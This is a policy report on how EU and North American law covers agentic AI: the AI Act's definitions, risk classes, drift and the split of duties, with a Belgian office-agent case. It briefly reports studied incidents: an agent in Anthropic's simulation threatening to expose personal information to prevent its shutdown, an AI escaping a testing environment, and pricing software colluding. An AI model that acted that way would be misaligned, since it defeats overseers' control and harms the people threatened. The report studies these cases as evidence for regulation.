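# Regulatory approaches to agentic AI in the European Union and North America and the gaps they leave

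## AI agents and the rules that apply to them in Europe and North America

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to write software, handle correspondence and buy goods, and individuals use them for everyday chores. In the European Union, the main law that applies to agents is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024. Older laws on data protection, contracts and product safety also apply. The United States, Canada and Mexico have no comparable general statute. Agents there fall under state laws, sector rules, ordinary contract and tort law, and voluntary standards. Several bills are still before legislatures.

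Hardly any of the laws that apply to AI agents in Europe and North America mention agents. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most commercial AI scored, sorted or recommended things for a person to act on. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Much of the current debate is therefore about whether concepts such as risk class, responsible party or human oversight still work when the software itself takes actions, such as sending an email.

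### What counts as an agent

Most current agents run in a loop. A developer connects a large language model (a program that generates text, including answers, code and plans) to a set of tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment account. Software sends the model a goal and a description of the tools. The model responds with a function call, structured text that names one tool and the values to use with it. The software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which selects the next step. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or somebody stops it. One instruction from a user can start hundreds of steps, of which the user may see only the last.

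No legislature in the EU or North America has settled on a legal definition of an AI agent. The European Commission's FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent must at least be able to take in and process input from an environment and, on that basis, execute actions that may affect the environment. A spam filter that moves messages into a junk folder would arguably qualify. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also requires that the system pursue complex goals over time, draw on external tools and resources, and operate with only limited or intermittent human oversight. This narrower definition is more useful for legal purposes because the difficulties come from long chains of actions with no person involved in them. Some writers also use the term "agentic AI", often to mean several agents working together, but usage varies and no legal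 rule depends on the term.

A chatbot returns text, such as a list of printer paper suppliers, to a person who decides what to do with it. An agent acts on its output itself, for example by ordering the paper. The boundary has become hard to draw in practice because popular chatbots now search the web and run code, and the same product can be a chatbot or an agent depending on which permissions the user has switched on.

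The AI Act does not cover fixed automation scripts, even when they act without supervision. An example is a macro that pays every invoice under 200 euros on the last day of the month, following steps that a person wrote in advance. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to get from input to output, and the recitals (the explanatory part of the statute) exclude software that only executes rules written by people. A faulty script can therefore do the same damage to a company's bank account as a faulty agent, but only the agent falls under the Act.

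Finally, the underlying model is a large file of numerical parameters that turns input into output. By itself, it cannot send email or make purchases. An agent combines a model with instructions, tools, memory, permissions and an interface, and often one company makes the model while another assembles the rest. The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, so a company's obligations depend on which of the two it provides.

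### Where agents strain the law

Gardhouse and colleagues trace the problem to unstated assumptions in the AI Act. Its rules make sense if a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay roughly the same afterwards, and the people involved have distinct roles among which responsibility can be divided. These assumptions hold reasonably well for a credit-scoring tool.

Their opening case shows these premises failing. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing stock, setting prices and managing inventory to make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted to what employees liked. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it was a computer program,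 it tried to contact the company's security team. Months later Anthropic repeated the trial with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same set-up at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two staged trials with 2025 models are little evidence of how often agents fail today, but they are better evidence of how agents fail. The agent made a series of individually plausible decisions that added up to a loss, under pressure from people who had discovered that it would give in.

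Several properties of AI agents strain different parts of the law. The most obvious is that agents take actions themselves. Much AI regulation relies on a person who reads a system's recommendation and can refuse it before it takes effect. If the software sends the rejection letter itself, something else has to provide that safeguard, and it is not obvious what.

Agents also plan over many steps, so harm can build up even when no single step looks wrong. A test that checks each output separately for accuracy or bias would probably have passed most of what the vending agent wrote.

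The risk an AI agent poses depends on its tools as well as its model. A model that is close to harmless with read access to a calendar is considerably riskier with a payment card, and whoever connects the card is often a customer unknown to the model's developer. Anyone assessing an agent before sale has to guess which tools it will be given and how it will change in use, because agents store notes from earlier tasks, developers replace the underlying model, and users add new tools. The AI Act acknowledges that systems may adapt after deployment, but its main safeguard for risky systems is a conformity assessment before they reach the market. This approach comes from product safety law, where products such as toasters are sold in the same form in which the manufacturer tested them.

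When two companies' agents bargain with each other, the outcome depends on both agents, and neither developer can have tested them together. Rules that require notifying the person on the other side, or that protect that person from manipulation, hardly apply when the other side is also software.

### The Commission's reading of the AI Act

The European Commission holds that the AI Act already covers agents. It does not treat them as a separate category of AI, and it considers the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "sufficient to cover AI agents".

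Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, in substance, as a model of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many other systems. Based on these definitions, the Commission says an agent will typically contain at least one GPAI model and will usually have some form of interface, which turns the model into a system. The rules for GPAI models and the rules for AI systems then both apply to the same product. The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for quite different things.

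The Act assigns duties to people and companies according to their role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. The Act applies to providers based anywhere, including California, if they place a system or model on the EU market. It also applies when a system's output is used in the EU.

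The Commission points first to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require a provider to build safeguards into an agent's design. Transparency rules apply to agents that interact with people or generate content. An agent that counts as a high-risk system, such as one used in recruitment, will also have to meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban once they start to apply.

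The Act imposes extra duties on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Commission can place a model in this group based on criteria that include its autonomy and its use of tools. GPAI providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice, under which providers of models with systemic risk should consider autonomous capabilities and agentic use when they assess risk. These provisions are about the closest the EU rules come to addressing agents as such, but they apply to the model's developer and not to the companies that build or use the agent.

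The Commission's reading of the text is hard to fault, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems within the meaning of the Act. They differ from the Commission on how much follows from that, because most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. An agent is not necessarily high-risk, so it can fall squarely within Article 3 and still be subject to very few duties. The Commission describes its considerations as "only preliminary at this stage". The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models, is monitoring developments and may develop a strategy for agents. It has also put out a tender that includes work on evaluating their safety and security. The Commission's page of answers does not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the definitions differently.

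### The instruments as they stand in December 2026

The AI Act applies in stages. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which the Council of the EU approved on 29 June 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, the amendment also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, bringing the number of prohibited practices to nine.

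In the United States, AI regulation has so far come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most powerful models, focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The think tank considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The White House, by contrast, issued an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the three laws still stand.

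Two proposals in Congress would set federal rules. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its three sponsors have published an outline and are still seeking comments on the forthcoming legislative text, according to the Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The proposals differ on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on the matters it covers, while the SAFE AI Act would let states go further.

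| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: prohibited practices | In force | Eight bans since February 2025; the ninth from December 2026 |
| AI Act: duties for GPAI models | In force | Since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: transparency rules (Article 50) | In force | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Postponed by the Digital Omnibus | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
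| GPAI Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Published July 2025 |
| US executive order on state AI laws | In force; instructs federal agencies | December 2025 |
| California SB-53 | In force | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB-315 | Enacted | 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill before House committees | Introduced 23 July 2026; revisions proposed 19 November 2026 |
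| SAFE AI Act | Outline; bill text still to come | 19 November 2026 |

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose and adds rules for the underlying models, while American laws and bills focus on the developers of frontier models, usually models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties would start with developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and the bill would leave the regulation of deployers and users to other law. A company that buys access to such a model and builds an agent from it would ordinarily not be covered. It is a little odd to regulate companies by the size of their models and budgets when the incidents that prompted the sponsors involved systems acting on their own. In the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan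 Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and Jacobs gave much the same reason for the SAFE AI Act.

Such differences may last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds rough agreement on the outlines of frontier AI regulation but disagreement on definitions and scope. It warns that such details have held up legislation before.

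### Canada and Mexico

Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was the third part of Bill C-27, which reached Parliament in June 2022 and got as far as committee study. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, leaving Canada without broad federal rules specific to AI (DLA Piper, 2026). Nobody in government seems eager to revive AIDA. According to a separate DLA Piper (2026) bulletin, Canada's technology sector had objected that AIDA could be more restrictive than the EU's AI Act, a hard position to defend for a middle power trying to attract and keep AI companies.

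Canada's five-year strategy of 4 June 2026, *AI for All*, announces no new omnibus statute, according to Fasken's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026). Narrower bills followed within days, including Bill C-36, a privacy bill that had its first reading on 15 June. It takes over the privacy part of the old package and leaves out AI. In late July, the bill's official record, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), listed it at second reading, with no debate yet at that stage.

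Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, says its effect will depend heavily on details still to be worked out (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). One such detail is whether "chatbot" covers agents. An agent that places orders and files documents may never converse with a member of the public, so a duty defined around conversation could miss it.

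Mexico has draft AI laws but has not enacted one. Ruiz Ruiz (2026), a senator from the governing Morena party, proposed a national AI law in February, arguing in part that the country will fall behind economies that already legislate for AI and invest in it. In June two opposition deputies, González González and Sandoval Hernández (2026), proposed a general law on the regulation and ethical use of AI (*Ley General para la Regulación y Uso Ético de la Inteligencia Artificial*). Another Senate proposal resulted from ten months of consultation with experts. According to the business daily El Cronista, it classifies infringements as minor, serious or very serious, and the very serious ones include operating autonomous systems capable of causing serious harm to people.

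This last clause is the closest thing to a rule about agents among the measures pending in North America. It is also very broad, because it applies to systems based on what they could do, and nearly any competent agent with access to the right machinery could hurt someone. Its scope would depend a good deal on how courts interpret "capable".

### An office agent in Belgium

These rules are easier to test against a single example. A Belgian firm with 40 employees uses an AI agent for office work. The firm bought the agent from an integrator, a software company that assembles agents from other companies' models, and the integrator built this one on a GPAI model from a laboratory in the United States. The agent reads the firm's incoming email, shortlists job applicants, orders supplies on a company card, and negotiates prices and delivery dates with a supplier's agent.

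This arrangement is ordinary, and on a first reading the AI Act's roles fit it well. The American laboratory is the provider of a GPAI model. The integrator, if it sells the agent under its own name, is the provider of an AI system, and the firm is its deployer. The supplier is the deployer of a different system, whose provider may have had no dealings with anyone else in the chain.

Suppose a job application arrives by email one morning. The agent reads it, compares it with the job description and ranks the candidate eleventh of sixty. A colleague's message then mentions that toner is running low. The agent checks the usual shop and finds that the price has risen by a fifth, so it negotiates with the supplier's agent instead, accepts a discount in exchange for a twelve-month order, and pays the first instalment by card. By lunchtime, with no human contribution beyond the message about toner,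 the candidate has probably lost a chance at the job and the firm may have a year-long contract.

In December 2026, the EU's AI rules cover fairly little of what the agent did this morning. The bans apply, but nothing it did looks like prohibited manipulation. The transparency rules apply where the agent deals with natural persons, so they cover any reply to the applicant but not exchanges with the supplier's software. The laboratory has duties as a model provider, but none of them concern toner purchases. General law, including data protection, employment and contract law, still applies and for now provides most of the relevant regulation.

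If the same firm were in Toronto, that general law would apply to it, but no AI statute would. In Chicago, the Illinois frontier law could bind the laboratory but would impose no duties on the integrator or the firm in those roles. Of the four jobs, only shortlisting applicants is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the duties attached to it begin on 2 December 2027.

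## How risk classes based on intended purpose apply to general-purpose agents

The AI Act classifies an AI system mainly by what its provider intends it to do. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. This purpose is easy to identify for software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose agent can do anything its tools allow, so its risk class may depend on a single sentence in the provider's sales material.

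The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May, is the most detailed guide to these questions. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow them.

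### The steps of classification

A provider starts with Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. Few office agents risk falling under it, although small design choices can matter. For example, the Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces, but only where the system relies on biometric data. As the Commission interprets this, an agent that inferred a colleague's mood from her typing rhythm would be using biometric data, but one that inferred it from the words she typed would not.

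Under Article 6, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses and meets the legal definition of a medical device.

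Most agents that become high-risk will do so under Article 6(2), which covers only the specific uses listed in Annex III. Those uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Having a person approve every output does not lower the risk class because, the European Commission reasons, human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

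Article 6(3) lets some systems out again. A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk class if it only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or
- prepares material for an assessment.

The Commission wants authorities to read these exceptions narrowly. A system does not qualify for any of them if it profiles people by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as reliability or performance at work. The provider decides whether an exception applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider, and can penalize it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

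Agents have less room to use the exceptions than simpler software does. Under the draft, components that jointly influence a decision about a person count as one system, and the Commission extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore cannot split recruitment into a CV reader, a scorer and an email writer and claim an exception for each. Another paragraph of the draft withholds the exceptions from any system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever their purpose. Read literally, that paragraph would deny an interview scheduler an exception merely because an agent runs it. The Commission probably did not mean this, since it preserves the exceptions elsewhere for procedural functions that are separable. The final text needs to clarify the point.

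The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and the means for human oversight. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which the provider performs itself for recruitment and most other Annex III uses. The provider must keep monitoring the system after sale.

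### The office agent, task by task

Shortlisting applicants is the easiest to classify of the four jobs that the Belgian firm gives its agent. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters who remain free to override it. It is enough that the output appreciably influences the process, even if it does not decide who gets the job, and an agent that places a candidate eleventh of sixty does so. Ranking people by suitability will normally also be profiling, which rules out the exceptions.

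The draft makes an exception for other recruitment tasks, such as scheduling interviews, acknowledging applications and filing CVs in a searchable database, provided that the software does nothing more. In this agent, CV filing would lose the exception because it feeds the ranking, but the acknowledgement email would probably keep it.

Sorting the firm's general correspondence is not a listed use. That could change if a manager made a single request, such as asking the agent which employee takes longest to answer customers. Point 4(b) covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, and the agent already has access to the mailbox it would need to answer the manager's question.

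Annex III does not list ordering toner. It lists employment because a decision about an applicant can affect that person's livelihood and can discriminate, whereas a bad toner order costs the firm money. The amount at stake does not affect the risk class, so an agent that can spend the company's entire balance is in the same class as one that orders a box of pens. Negotiating with the supplier's agent is outside the list for the same reason, though self-employed suppliers complicate this. In a footnote, the Commission explains that software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because a bidder might be self-employed, unless in practice it selects or excludes the person instead of the proposal. Comparing two freelance cleaners' quotes should therefore not be high-risk, but scoring the cleaners on their reliability might count as selecting workers.

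However, the Act classifies whole systems, so an agent sold for all four jobs is high-risk because one of them is recruitment. The integrator could keep the other three out of the high-risk class by selling recruitment as a separate product.

### When the provider's terms forbid recruitment

The integrator might prefer to keep one product and prohibit recruitment in its terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues note that, until recently, it was unsettled whether a provider's own description of its agent was enough to keep it out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's fairly strict draft, authorities will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A prohibition in the terms of service therefore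 does little to exclude recruitment if the product's website shows the agent sorting CVs.

If every document clearly and concretely excludes use in recruitment, the agent is not high-risk when the integrator sells it. A customer that uses it to shortlist candidates anyway changes its intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations.

Nannini and colleagues advise companies that build general agent platforms either to restrict the purpose by technical means as well as by contract, or to design for the most demanding risk class they can foresee. Technical restriction is hard because an agent with the tools to compare supplier quotes can also rank CVs. The integrator would have to recognise the task from its content and block it, and a determined user could probably get around the block by rephrasing the request.

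### The argument that intended purpose fails for agents

Classifying AI systems by intended purpose assumes that a provider can fix a purpose in advance, that the system's behaviour stays close to that purpose, and that a single assessment stays valid. Critics argue that agents undermine all three assumptions.

An agent's purpose is difficult to fix in advance because one design serves many uses. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes can be technically identical, although the CV screener must meet the full high-risk requirements and the note-taker has only transparency duties. The Commission responds by treating breadth itself as a purpose, which closes the most obvious loophole. This also gives providers of general office agents a strong reason to exclude all the Annex III uses in every document they publish, and I expect most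 of them to do so. Customers would then bear much of the burden of staying within the purpose.

A different kind of evidence challenges the assumption that an agent's behaviour stays near its intended purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company, with access to internal emails and a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the emails that management planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose unrelated personal information, also found in the emails, unless management cancelled the plan. The setting was artificial, but the case is awkward for the Act because the agent was still pursuing the goal it had been given. If a purchasing agent resorted to threats, its class under Annex III would not change, because its intended purpose would still be purchasing.

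Defenders of the Act reply that the law is technology-neutral and already covers the uses that matter, a case Nannini and colleagues make well. The drafters regulated AI systems by function so that the definitions would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. How an agent is regulated should depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. A biased shortlist harms an applicant equally whether an agent or an older scoring program produced it.

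This reply seems right for recruitment but is much less persuasive for uses that are not on the list. Nannini and colleagues themselves conclude that the EU's General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover standalone software, and that the Cyber Resilience Act covers cybersecurity but not other harm a product may do. No EU law therefore requires the provider of an ordinary office agent to show before sale that normal use will not hurt anyone. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses, but Article 7 limits additions to the eight existing areas. Spending a company's money belongs to none of them, so covering it would take new legislation.

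### Substantial modification and drift

The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, which guards against relying on an assessment that is no longer valid. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The rule works reasonably well for a new software version because it is clear when the change was made and who made it.

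An agent's behavior can change without anyone updating it. Suppose a Belgian firm uses an agent to rank job applicants, and the agent keeps notes between tasks. A manager turns down three applicants with career gaps, the agent records this as a preference, and from then on it ranks similar applicants lower. The system now treats people with career gaps differently than it did when the provider tested it.

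Nannini and colleagues classify such cases by how the change comes about. Choosing among documented tools, adapting within a session and looking up documents are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them. Retraining the model on data from its use may well be a substantial modification, unless the original assessment covered it. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent combines its tools in unforeseen ways or builds up memory that gradually changes what it does. The career-gap notes would count as drift unless the provider had anticipated that kind of memory and tested its effects.

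Older product law does not help much. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, a software change creates a new product if it meets three conditions. The change must alter the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it must change the hazard or raise the risk, and someone must then make the modified product available or put it into service. This test suits a firmware update, but drift has no single moment of modification, and the same copy of the software keeps running. Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch as the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

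They therefore draw the strong conclusion that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. To meet the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale, a provider must be able to show that its agent still behaves within the limits it assessed and to detect when it does not.

The conclusion interprets the requirements correctly, but the word "now" is wrong. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, when the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them. For recruitment agents, the conclusion describes the position from December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the cut-off date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether drift counts as a change in design.

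The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. This would make many changes traceable but would not necessarily show which of them matter, and they acknowledge that no validated methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems have been published.

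### Accuracy, robustness and fairness

Even an agent that never drifted would be hard to measure against some of the high-risk requirements. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy presupposes a standard for judging whether an output is right. In image recognition, testers can compare the output with labelled pictures. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. Testing for consistency does not avoid this problem, since evaluators usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

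This objection also applies to a conventional CV-screening program, because there was never a correct answer to whether a candidate belonged eleventh or ninth. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge this by citing a German legal commentary that makes a similar criticism of the rule for AI systems in general. Agents add a sequence of steps, which scoring each output separately does not capture. Asking the model to explain its steps is not a reliable substitute, because the explanation may not reflect what produced the result.

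Robustness fits agents better, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. But Article 15 treats it mostly as resistance to technical faults and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning, it focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with adaptive pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins at consumers' expense. No component had failed, so a backup system would not have helped.

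Article 9 partly corrects this by requiring continuous risk management, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It may not cover harm that arises when an agent interacts with other people's software. Deployers decide which tools and permissions an agent gets, but on performance the Act requires them to do little more than monitor the system and keep logs.

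The Act addresses fairness mainly through rules on data. Providers must examine their datasets for bias, and may process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct that bias. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that this assumes the provider brings in the sensitive data, measures the bias, corrects it and deletes the data, in that order. An agent that takes in new information every day would need the check repeatedly. The notes about career gaps, for example, were not in any dataset the integrator could have examined before sale.

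The Act also requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. A private employer that shortlists applicants with an agent does not have to make this assessment, which is surprising because recruitment is prominent in discussions of algorithmic bias. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities.

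### North American rules on consequential decisions

Colorado came closest to copying the European approach with its 2024 AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" systems. On 14 May 2026, before the act had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the legislature removed risk assessment programmes, impact assessments and the duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

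Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and computes outputs, such as rankings or scores, that "materially influence" a consequential decision (Mondaq, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*). These include decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). Companies must notify people and explain adverse outcomes, and the people affected gain rights to correction and meaningful human review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes these duties as more targeted than the old ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

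California and Quebec regulate similar decisions through privacy law. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply when a business uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or credit. Businesses must give notice beforehand, explain the logic on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Quebec's private-sector privacy act, as amended by Law 25, applies to decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The organisation must tell the person that the decision was automated, give the reasons on request, and let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

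| Rule | Trigger | Effect of a human reviewer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III | Intended purpose includes a listed use | None on the class, except as evidence for an exception | 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Still covered if the influence is material | 1 January 2027, subject to litigation |
| California regulations | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Not covered if the reviewer analyses the output and can change the decision | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
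| Quebec privacy act | Decision based exclusively on automated processing | Not covered if a person takes a real part in the decision | September 2023 |

All three North American rules depend on how an organisation uses the software, so a prohibition in the seller's brochure does not settle whether they apply. This suits general-purpose agents fairly well, but the rules are weaker where a person reviews the agent's output. If the office agent ranks sixty applicants and a manager reads only the top ten applications, the ranking would very probably count in Colorado as having influenced the outcome for the eleventh candidate. In California, if the firm is large enough for the state's privacy law to apply, its lawyer would argue that a manager made the choice, and the candidate would answer that nobody looked at her application. The firm could make the same argument in Quebec, where the word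 "exclusively" gives it somewhat more support.

None of these rules would apply to the toner order or the negotiation with the supplier's agent. Like Annex III, they focus on decisions about people, so they do not cover an agent that wastes money or deletes files. They also require explanations and review more than testing.

### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

American regulators have long expected banks to validate and monitor the models they rely on for tasks such as scoring borrowers, a practice called model risk management. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced guidance that had shaped this practice for fifteen years. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced the new guidance.

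The OCC says the federal guidance on model risk management excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A large bank therefore has federal guidance on validating a conventional credit-scoring model, but none in this document on validating an agent that gathers a borrower's documents, runs that model and sends the refusal.

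Banks' agents remain subject to the law despite the exclusion. Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, and lending and consumer protection statutes apply whatever software a bank uses. But novelty is an odd reason to withhold guidance on managing risk, since banks know least about new and fast-changing models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out how to handle agentic AI for themselves. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators intend to ask for information on AI models, including agentic ones.

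## Dividing duties among model developers, agent builders and users

The AI Act sets duties according to an agent's risk class and divides them among the companies that make and use the agent. Each company needs information that another has. In the Belgian example, the American laboratory knows how it trained the model, the integrator knows what it built around the model, and the firm knows what the agent does in daily use.

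### The split for the office agent

As provider of a GPAI model, the laboratory must document the model's capabilities and limits and inform the companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the laboratory must also assess and reduce that risk. Because the agent shortlists applicants, the integrator must meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, which include giving the firm instructions that cover how the agent performs and where it fails. The firm, as deployer, must follow those instructions, monitor the agent and keep its logs.

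*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) describes a similar division for identifying risks. Model providers map broad pathways to harm, system providers work out more specific scenarios, and deployers do little more than fill in a form. Most knowledge in this scheme passes from model developers to users, but with agents, users also have to pass a good deal back to developers.

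| Task | Who must do it | Missing fact | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the ranking of applicants | Integrator | The model's known failure modes | Laboratory |
| Assess foreseeable uses of the model | Laboratory | That the agent ranks people and holds a payment card | Integrator and firm |
| Monitor the agent after sale | Integrator | Which notes the agent has stored about past applicants | Firm |
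| Watch for changes in performance | Firm | When a new model version replaces the old one | Laboratory, then integrator |
| Assess the effect of web searches | Integrator | How the search service selects and changes its results | Search company |
| Assess the negotiation with the supplier | Integrator and firm | The instructions given to the supplier's agent | Supplier |

The problems in the last two rows are the hardest to fix. The search company may not know that a recruitment agent uses its service, and the supplier has a commercial interest in keeping its instructions secret.

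### When a buyer becomes a provider

The roles can change after the sale. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market,
- substantially modifies such a system and it remains high-risk, or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

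A firm with 40 employees could do any of these without noticing. Passing the agent on to a sister company as its own "hiring assistant" would count as rebranding, although a contract could leave the duties with the integrator. Retraining the agent on the firm's past hiring decisions might well be a substantial modification. If the agent was sold only for correspondence, using it to shortlist applicants would change its purpose.

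The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the Digital Omnibus, Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

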